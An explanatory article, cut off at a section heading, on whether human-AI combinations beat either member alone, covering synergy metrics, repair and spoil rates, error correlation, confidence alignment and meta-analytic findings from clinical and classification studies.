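# Human-AI synergy and concept alignment: whether interactive human input makes the combined system better

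## Two questions about putting a person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person takes part in the AI's work, for instance by supplying examples, checking answers or making the final decision. People who build such systems often expect two benefits. The first is human-AI synergy, where the person and the AI together do better work than either would alone. The second is better concept alignment, where the AI comes closer to what the person means by an instruction.

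Sorting photographs illustrates both questions. Suppose a person wants an AI to pick out the pictures that show "healthy food" from a collection of several thousand. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) used this example to study how people can train an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, on ideas that differ from person to person. Fresh fruit and fried fast food are fairly easy to classify. A salad with a creamy dressing is a borderline case, meaning that the person's definition so far does not clearly include or exclude it. The AI will still classify the salad, and the person may disagree with the result.

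If the person steps in to help, two questions need separate answers. Does the pair sort the photographs better than the person or the AI would alone? And does the person's input bring the AI's concept of healthy food closer to the person's own? Someone who fixes the AI's mistakes one at a time may end up with a well-sorted collection and an AI that repeats the same mistakes on the next batch. Conversely, if concept alignment were complete, the AI would sort every picture as the person would on careful reflection. The person's checking could then only add errors, so the pair could not do better than the AI alone.

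### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two standards for judging a pair. Write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for that of the AI alone, and HAI for that of the two together. Human augmentation means that the human with the AI does better than the human alone:

HAI > H

Human-AI synergy means that the human with the AI does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone:

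HAI > max(H, AI)

A pair can meet the lower standard but miss the higher one, as in this invented example. The person alone sorts 70% of the photographs correctly, and the AI alone sorts 85%. When the person sees the AI's suggestions and makes the final choice, the result is 80%. The pair does 10 percentage points better than the person alone, so there is human augmentation, but 5 points worse than the AI alone, so there is no synergy. If the pair had reached 90%, there would have been both.

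The right standard depends on which alternatives are available. Vaccaro and colleagues note that human augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, the AI cannot work alone, so the useful comparison is between doctors with the AI and doctors without it. No such constraint requires a person to sort photographs, so the combination is worth using only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. An experiment that never tests the AI alone cannot show whether the combination meets this standard. With the invented figures, such an experiment would show the gain of 10 points over the person alone but miss the loss of 5 points relative to the AI alone.

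Whether a human-AI pair shows synergy also depends on how the experimenter measures performance. A pair may be less accurate overall than the AI alone and still be the better choice if the person catches rare but serious errors, a possibility Vaccaro and colleagues raise for radiology and bail decisions. A measure that weighted errors by severity might then show synergy even though accuracy showed a loss.

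Many researchers call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is a purely relative standard. If a person sorts 40% of the photographs correctly and an AI sorts 45%, they achieve synergy by reaching 50% together, even though half the photographs are still sorted incorrectly. The standard also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it. One extra correct photograph in a hundred counts as synergy even if it took the person a whole weekend.

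### Concepts and concept alignment

Here, a concept is the set of distinctions a person or model uses to decide what a word applies to. One person may judge whether food is healthy by its sugar content and whether it is fried, and another by portion size. A model might rely mostly on whether there are vegetables in the picture. All three would call a bowl of plain steamed broccoli healthy, but they would disagree about a large plate of vegetable tempura.

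Concept alignment is the degree to which a person and an AI apply a concept in the same way where it matters for the task. They do not need to agree completely. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people talking about apples, who understand each other well enough even though one is thinking of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. Similarly, a person and an AI can disagree about whether smoothies are healthy without affecting how they sort a collection that contains no smoothies. Rane and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, an AI that understands the world through the same concepts as humans. Agreement on a set of photographs is not enough to show this, because a model can reach the person's answers in a different way and diverge when the pictures change.

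Value alignment, by contrast, concerns whether an AI system acts in accordance with human goals and principles. Two people can both value eating healthy food but disagree about whether granola is healthy. Likewise, an AI could be set up to serve the person's wish for healthy food and still fill the folder with the wrong pictures. This is one reason Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that concepts have to be aligned before values.

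Any score for sorting depends on an answer key, and the choice of key determines what the score measures. If a dietitian supplies the answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong, so the score can show whether they do better together. If the person supplies the answers, the AI's score shows how closely its concept matches the person's. Someone who thinks fruit juice is healthy may teach the AI to label it healthy, which raises the AI's score on the person's key and lowers it on the dietitian's. Wang and colleagues found that people often begin with only a vague idea of what they want and work it out as they look at borderline cases, so a key the person wrote at the start may no longer match their views by the end.

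### Four ways of giving input

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to reveal a concept or preference in a form that a system can use. For a task like this one, there are four main methods. The person can label examples, marking each of a few hundred photographs as healthy food or not, and leave the AI to find the pattern. The person can answer questions, such as whether a very large portion of an otherwise healthy dish still counts. The person can revise a written definition that the AI applies, for instance by adding that a light drizzle of cream is acceptable but a thick layer is not. Or the person can correct concepts that a model predicts before it answers. If the model has recorded "fried" for a roasted potato, the person changes that entry and the model recomputes its answer. These methods can be combined, and Wang and colleagues used both labels and a revised definition.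 One new sentence in a definition can change the AI's answers on thousands of photographs, for better or worse, whereas a single label directly settles only one.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all photographs the AI sorts correctly, is a misleading score when few of the photographs belong in the category. Suppose the person has labelled 200 photographs and counts 40 of them as healthy food. The AI flags 60 as healthy, including 30 of the person's 40. It has made 30 false alarms and missed 10 healthy photographs, so it has sorted 160 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 80%. A program that never flagged anything would also score 80%, because it would be right about the 160 photographs that don't belong.

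Two other measures, precision and recall, avoid this problem. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong, here 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Of the items that belong, recall is the share that the AI flagged, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Either one is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. An AI that flags every picture has perfect recall, and an AI that flags only the picture it is most sure of will probably have perfect precision.

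F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the AI in the example, this gives 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. The table compares the AI with the two lazy strategies.

| Strategy | Pictures flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI in the example | 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0.80 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
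| Flag everything | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. An ordinary average would give the AI 0.63 and flagging everything 0.60, making them look almost equally good. Stanford NLP's textbook section *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* gives a more extreme example. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning every document gives an ordinary average of about 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

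F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit every user. Someone choosing pictures for a clinic's waiting room would rather miss some good salads than include a doughnut. Someone assembling a complete archive may not mind removing a few doughnuts by hand if it means missing fewer salads. Weighted versions of the score can favor either precision or recall.

Wang and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy because their participants' personal definitions divided the test pictures unevenly between the two categories. Their results also show how much the scores depend on whose labels the model is scored against. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 200 test pictures using only the initial description of "healthy food". Measured against the labels of one group of participants, its average recall was 0.99 and its average precision 0.33. It found almost everything these people considered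 healthy, but two thirds of what it flagged was food they would have left out, or not food at all. The average F1 was 0.48. (This is the mean of the participants' individual F1 scores, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the average recall and precision.) Measured against the labels of a second group, the model had a recall of 0.92, a precision of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.82.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how complex the participants' understanding of the concept was. The groups were very small, with nine people in the whole study. They had also used different tools to define the concept before labelling the pictures, which may have affected what they counted as healthy. Even so, a model that seems to recognise healthy food may work much better for some people than for others.

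### Hedges' g

F1 measures the performance of a single sorter. Researchers need a common scale to compare a human-AI pair with a person working alone and combine results across experiments, because one experiment may record the percentage of correct answers, another the minutes taken, and another a quality rating. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average.

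Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sets out the calculation. One subtracts one group's average from the other's and divides by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within the two groups. The result is known as Cohen's d. It tends to come out too large in small samples, so one multiplies it by a correction that depends on the group sizes n₁ and n₂:

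g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

With the same invented accuracies, ten people sort photographs alone and average 70%, while ten others sort them with the AI's help and average 80%. The standard deviation in each group is 10 points, so d = 10/10 = 1. The correction for twenty people multiplies d by 1 − 3/71, which makes g about 0.96. With a hundred people in each group, the correction would hardly matter, and g would be above 0.99.

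That figure measures human augmentation. For synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues replace the human-alone group with whichever of the human or the AI performed better on average, here the AI at 85%. Suppose the AI worked through ten batches of photographs and its scores had the same spread. The difference is then −5 points, d is −0.5 and g is about −0.48. A negative value means that the pair did worse than the better of the two did alone. When lower scores are better, as with errors or minutes, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g always favours the pair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same signs in real experiments, with an average g of 0.53 for human augmentation and −0.35 for synergy.

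By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens warns against applying these labels rigidly, since they are arbitrary and a small effect can have large consequences. For example, a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates would be worth having even if its g were only 0.1. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, also cautions that the same real difference produces different values of g when participants vary more in one study than in another. If the people sorting photographs had varied more, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the AI's help would still have been worth 10 percentage points, but g would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.48.

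## What a combination must do to beat both its members

When a person checks an AI's answers, the pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. How hard that is depends on how accurate the AI already is, whether the two make the same mistakes, and how well the person can tell which answers to change.

### Repairing and spoiling answers

Let a be the accuracy of the AI alone. The repair rate r is the share of the AI's wrong answers that end up right in the joint decision. The spoil rate s is the share of its right answers that end up wrong. The pair's right answers are then the AI's right answers that survive, a(1 − s), plus the wrong ones that the pair repairs, (1 − a)r:

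accuracy of the pair = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

This is greater than a only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, or equivalently if

r / s > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one.

In the earlier invented example, the person alone sorts 70% of the photographs correctly, the AI alone 85%, and the two together 80%. Out of 1,000 photographs, the AI gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Suppose the person repairs 60 of the 150 errors and spoils 110 of the 850 right answers, which leaves 800 correct. The repair rate is 0.40 and the spoil rate about 0.13, so the person is about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. This shows some skill, but the ratio would have to be above 5.7 for the pair to beat this AI. With the same two rates, the person and an AI that was right only 70% of the time would together get about 73% right.

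The required ratio rises steeply with the AI's accuracy. The last column of the table assumes the person corrects half of the AI's errors.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Errors per 1,000 answers | Ratio r/s must exceed | Spoil rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

As an AI gets more accurate, a person checking its answers has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the AI gets 990 of 1,000 answers right and the person corrects five of the ten errors, the person can spoil at most four right answers for the combination to beat the AI alone. The possible gain is also smaller, since even a perfect checker could add only one percentage point. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, although the formula doesn't depend on this.

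The condition for beating the person has the same form. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, R the share of the person's wrong answers that end up right with the AI's help, and S the share of their right answers that end up wrong. The pair beats the person only if

R / S > h / (1 − h)

In the example, the person alone gets 700 photographs right and 300 wrong. If the AI's help leads them to fix 150 of the errors and abandon 50 of the right answers, R is 0.50 and S is about 0.07, so their ratio is 7, above the required 2.3. Synergy requires meeting the conditions for both members, but the condition for the more accurate member is always harder to meet.

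### Eight patterns of reliance

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also takes the person's unaided answer into account. That answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, called reliance patterns. The last column of the table shows how many times each pattern occurred in a study where 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans.

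| Person alone | AI | Final decision | Reliance pattern | Knee MRI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
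| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |

The AI was wrong in 306 of these decisions, and the radiologists' final answer was right in 203 of them, a repair rate of 0.66. The AI was right in 1,242 decisions, and the radiologists' final answer was wrong in 249 of them, a spoil rate of 0.20. The repair rate was therefore 3.3 times the spoil rate, short of the 4.1 times needed to beat this AI.

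Campagner and colleagues first consider pairs that satisfy a condition they call Agreement: whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is final. For such pairs, synergy requires two things, which together are also enough:

- **Human Correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

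If the AI is the more accurate member, the combination beats both members exactly when Human Correction holds. If the person is more accurate, the same is true of Algorithmic Correction. The radiologists did not meet Human Correction, because they kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases.

A more general condition covers pairs that sometimes depart from a shared answer. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order person, AI, final decision, so that P(101) is the probability that the person is right, the AI wrong and the final decision right. Synergy occurs exactly when both of these hold:

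P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The first line can be rearranged to show that the probability of a repair, P(101) + P(001), must exceed the probability of a spoiled answer, P(010) + P(110). This is the repair and spoil condition written as probabilities, and the second line is its counterpart for the person. Since both are arithmetic, they hold for any task with right and wrong answers. They can be used to find where a pair lost its advantage, but they can't be used to predict how people will behave.

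The conditions also show that usually making the right choice may not be enough. Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as usually accepting the AI's correction when one's own answer is wrong, and usually keeping one's own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. Suppose that on 260 of the 1,000 photographs the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and the person accepts 150 of these corrections and rejects 110. On another 110 photographs the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer on 60. The person chooses correctly more often than not in both situations, but the pair repairs only 60 of the AI's answers and spoils 110.

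### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The repair and spoil rates below follow from the published counts.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | r | s | r/s | Needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
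| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
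| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.11 | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The AI improved the clinicians' accuracy in all seven studies, but synergy appeared only in the three where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed every time. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from stepping in, so that they no longer catch its mistakes.

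In the four failures, the clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they overrode it too often, not because they deferred to it too much. In the knee study, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one 238 times. The corresponding counts were 12 and 102 for the heart traces, 75 and 649 for bleeding, and 61 and 350 for inflammatory lesions. The clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

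Human Correction also becomes harder to achieve as the AI gets more accurate, even if people behave the same way, because the AI is right in a larger share of the disagreements. None of the studies varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same, so they can't separate this arithmetic effect from a psychological one. Five of the seven AIs were simulated. Both studies with a real AI, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, found synergy.

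The X-ray study had the largest gain, 9 percentage points over the clinicians alone, even though it did not meet the Agreement condition. The final decision was wrong in 16 cases where the clinician and the AI had both been right at first, and right in 10 cases where both had been wrong. The clinicians resolved disagreements so well that this net loss of six cases hardly mattered.

### Why shared errors leave little to repair

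When a person corrects an AI's error, it is usually because they already had the right answer. If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same photographs, the person has few chances to do this. The table shows two versions of the invented example. In both, the person alone is right on 700 of the 1,000 photographs and the AI alone on 850.

| | Mostly separate errors: AI right | Mostly separate errors: AI wrong | Mostly shared errors: AI right | Mostly shared errors: AI wrong |
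|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 590 | 110 | 680 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 260 | 40 | 170 | 130 |

With mostly separate errors, the person has the right answer for 110 of the AI's 150 mistakes. A pair that settled every disagreement correctly would get 960 photographs right. With mostly shared errors, the person can correct only 20 mistakes this way, and the best possible result falls to 870. The person would also have to find those 20 among 190 disagreements, in 170 of which the AI is right. The correlation between the two members' errors is about −0.03 in the first version and 0.52 in the second. (A correlation of 0 means that one member's errors say nothing about the other's, and 1 means that the two err on exactly the same items.)

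*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" to mean the items that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. It also points out that AI assistance can shrink the opportunity without changing the person's overall accuracy. In both versions of the example, the person is right 70% of the time, but their accuracy falls from 73% to 13% on the photographs that the AI gets wrong and rises from 69% to 80% on those it gets right. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the person had become much less useful as a check on the AI.

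The possible gain from combining people and AI can be small even when they seem to have different strengths. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions covering factual knowledge, reasoning about long texts and the detection of deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have added almost 9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%. The paper's rules for choosing between the answers, based on each side's stated confidence, added 0.4 points. The AI stated about as much confidence when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions to hand over to people.

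In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to establish how correlated the two members' errors can be before synergy becomes impossible. They consider rules that combine the members' answers and confidence levels, without any discussion that might produce a new answer. In their model, synergy is possible only if the error correlation is below a threshold. Above it, both members tend to be unsure when they disagree, so no rule can choose between them well enough to beat the better one. When the two are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, the threshold is approximately their accuracy, or about 0.5. With K categories instead of two, the threshold is divided by √(K − 1).

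The prediction was tested on 4,000 human-AI pairs from an image-classification experiment with 16 categories. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among pairs below the threshold, gains were larger when one member was much better than the other at being confident only when right.

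These results support the general claim that shared errors limit synergy, but the threshold is unreliable for accurate pairs. Guo and colleagues derive it for members whose accuracy is close to chance, then apply it to pairs that are 75% or 80% accurate. For two members at 80%, their full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also write that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but in their approximation the threshold rises with accuracy.

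### What a fixed rule can guarantee

Even when the errors are separate enough, the pair needs a rule for settling disagreements. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of the kind "trust whoever is more confident" is safe in every situation, even if both members judge their own reliability perfectly.

The theorem assumes that each member gives a calibrated probability. For example, if the person gives each photograph in a group a 90% chance of showing healthy food, 90% of them do. The combination rule uses only the two members' probabilities and always gives the same yes-or-no answer for the same pair. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate member, whatever the situation, it must essentially always follow the same member, except that it may follow the other when that member is completely certain.

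The following invented case uses the construction from their proof. There are 64 photographs, and the person and the AI are both calibrated.

| Photographs | Truth | Person's probability of "healthy" | AI's probability of "healthy" | Answer of the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | healthy | 0.9 | 1 | healthy |
| 27 | healthy | 1 | 0.9 | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | 1 | 0.4 | healthy |
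| 2 | healthy | 0.4 | 1 | healthy |
| 3 | not healthy | 0.9 | 0.4 | healthy |
| 3 | not healthy | 0.4 | 0.9 | healthy |

The person and the AI each make five mistakes alone, calling three unhealthy dishes healthy and two healthy dishes unhealthy. Trusting the more confident member produces six mistakes, as does averaging their probabilities. A rating of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten overall, but it is wrong every time the other member gives 0.4. Neither member can learn this exception from their own record, but someone who had seen both sets of ratings alongside the correct answers could learn it and sort all 64 photographs correctly.

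For yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy, the theorem rules out a guarantee of success in every possible situation, but it doesn't imply that pairs usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make success possible: the members' judgments are independent, or the rule draws on data about how the two behave together. They favor the second because independence between a person and an AI is hard to ensure. The exception for certainty also suggests a simple division of labor in which one member decides and the other steps in only to fix obvious mistakes.

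Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, reach a different set of limits by dividing a task into types of case. They make two assumptions. The pair's average error on each type depends only on the average errors of the person and the AI on that type, and it lies somewhere between them. The result is then a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the person that may differ from type to type. Synergy is impossible under these assumptions if:

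- each member performs equally well on every type of case;
- one member is at least as good as the other on every type; or
- the weight on the person is always the same.

One example of a successful combination involves doctors who grade the severity of a disease. The figures are the estimates' average errors, measured in grades, and half of the cases are of each type.

| | Doctor | AI | Weight on the doctor | Combined |
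|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair beats the AI because it gives the doctor more weight where the doctor is better. With a constant weight of 0.50, the combined error would be 0.625, halfway between the two members' errors.

In general, the combination beats both members when the benefit of this selectivity exceeds the loss from relying on the less accurate member. The loss is the gap between the members' average errors, multiplied by the average weight on the doctor, here 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The benefit is the covariance between the weight on the doctor and the doctor's advantage over the AI (how strongly the two rise and fall together), here 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the combination's gain over the AI.

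In the same example, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under their assumptions. If the pair did better than the doctor on every type of case, the AI would also have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the pair couldn't beat the AI.

The assumption that the pair's error lies between its members' errors fits a choice between two answers but is less suitable for numerical estimates. If a person puts a meal at 400 calories, an AI says 600 and the truth is 500, the average is right although both members were off by 100. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, makes a similar distinction using a stricter standard than synergy. He compares the pair with an imaginary judge who picks the better of the two answers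 in every case. A pair that only chooses between its members' answers can at best match this judge, while a pair that blends numerical estimates can beat it.

### Knowing when to override

The repair and spoil rates describe a pair's record, and measuring them requires knowing the correct answers. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, a person can't tell from a past record of synergy whether to trust the AI on the case at hand. To repair selectively, the person needs a way to distinguish the AI's likely errors from its right answers when deciding.

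A combination can beat both its members when the person has information that the AI lacks. A doctor may have talked to the patient, and a person sorting photographs of food may have cooked the meal and know that the vegetables were fried. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. A single fact like this can justify overriding the formula, even if the formula is usually more accurate than the observer.

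People may also overestimate how much new information the AI is giving them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though both used some of the same facts. For example, a person sees "low fat" on a package in the photograph and leans towards "healthy". The AI also says "healthy", based on the same label, and the person becomes more confident without having any new evidence.

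In their model, the effect depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps, and the pair can achieve synergy. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and synergy is possible only once the AI is good enough to make up for the person counting the shared information twice. If the overlap is large, assistance is never the best arrangement, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone does best once it has improved enough, provided people don't get better at using its advice. These results come from a mathematical model and don't show how often real pairs fall into each case.

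The other possibility is a useful confidence signal. An AI might report that it is 70% sure a photograph shows healthy food, and the person can weigh this against their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a condition called perfect confidence alignment. Under this condition, if both the person and the AI are more confident of "healthy" for one group of photographs than for another, the first group is at least as likely to be healthy. This differs from concept alignment because it concerns how the two confidence levels jointly relate to the correct answers, and doesn't require the person and the AI to apply the concept in the same way.

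When confidence alignment holds, a person can follow a simple policy of accepting an answer whenever the AI's confidence in it is above a cut-off set by their own confidence. Someone who already leans towards "healthy" might accept that answer when the AI's confidence in it is above 30%, and someone who leans against it only above 70%. When alignment fails, an answer can be less likely to be right even though both the person and the AI are more confident in it. A person who sensibly trusts the AI more as its confidence rises may then never reach the best decisions.

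Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people for a card game to test whether confidence alignment makes a difference in practice. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The participant then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could revise the guess.

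About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the remaining 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI in the fourth. The first three groups had the same calibrated AI but differed in which cards the game tended to show. In the group with the poorest alignment, the game favored black cards when a pile contained more red than the AI's estimate suggested, and red cards when it contained less. The participants' own confidence was therefore misleading in the cases where it could have improved on the AI's estimate. Misalignment was measured as the largest drop in the chance of red when neither the participant's nor the AI's confidence fell. It was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two.

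When their first guess was the worse bet, participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one than those in the poorly aligned group. Some of this large difference could come from shared errors rather than alignment. In the poorly aligned group, the misleading cards also pulled people's first guesses towards the AI's estimate, so the two disagreed less often and the AI had fewer chances to correct a bad guess.

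The fourth group is a cleaner test because its participants saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as those shown to the poorly aligned group. The researchers changed only the AI's estimates, using the extra data to correct them for each level of the participants' own confidence. Misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the share of good final guesses rose by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this increase was strong in rounds where the first guess was good and weak where it was bad. So the correction helped, but much less than one might expect from comparing the first three groups.

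Confidence alignment might also help people learn when to override an AI. Without it, a person has to learn the best response to each combination of their own confidence and the AI's separately. The card game had four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, which makes 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, the person only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on the card-game data and on a second dataset of 15,063 human predictions. Algorithms that used this structure made better decisions while learning than one that didn't, in every group and task except guessing people's incomes from census data. The learners were computer programs, so it is still untested whether people would also learn faster.

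A person's confidence is useful for overriding the AI only if it contains information that the AI's confidence doesn't. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then decided again. They switched from disagreeing to agreeing with the AI in 19% of the tasks, and their final confidence was closer to the AI's than their initial confidence was. Matching the AI's confidence is different from the confidence alignment in the card game and could undermine it. A person who is sure whenever the AI is sure can't use their own confidence to detect when the AI is confidently wrong.

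## What experiments have found about human-AI combinations

People usually do better at a task when an AI helps them, but on average the two together do worse than whichever does better alone. This is supported by two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, one covering AI systems from 2020 to 2023 and the other covering generative AI. Results vary widely around both averages, and some experiments have found clear synergy.

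### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI systems. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covered 370 effect sizes.

The average g was 0.64 for human augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 for synergy (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The size and even the sign of the synergy result depended on the type of task and on whether the human or the AI was better alone.

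| Experiments | Average g for synergy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "healthy" and "not healthy". In a creation task, they make something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval for their average effect includes zero. The evidence that creation tasks go better than decision tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce synergy.

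Synergy was most negative when the AI alone outperformed people alone, but human augmentation was above average in those cases, at 0.74, because people have the most to gain from an AI that is much better than they are.

Two tasks from one study illustrate the reversal, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy in both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
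| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so the pair could beat it only if people's repair rate was more than 2.7 times their spoil rate. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have repaired at least 63% of the AI's errors, and their repair rate must have been at least seven times their spoil rate. The final accuracy on the reviews implies that the repair rate there was at most 2.4 times the spoil rate.

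Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the three authors, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Someone who spots fake reviews only slightly better than chance would have little basis for rejecting the AI's verdict. A simpler explanation may be that more accurate people have more right answers to contribute. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people would have the right answer for 81% of the AI's mistakes on birds but only 55% of its mistakes on reviews. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

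Synergy was not significantly better on average when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence, though both are popular design choices. In more than 95% of the systems, the human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so these findings are weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

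### An automated meta-analysis of generative AI

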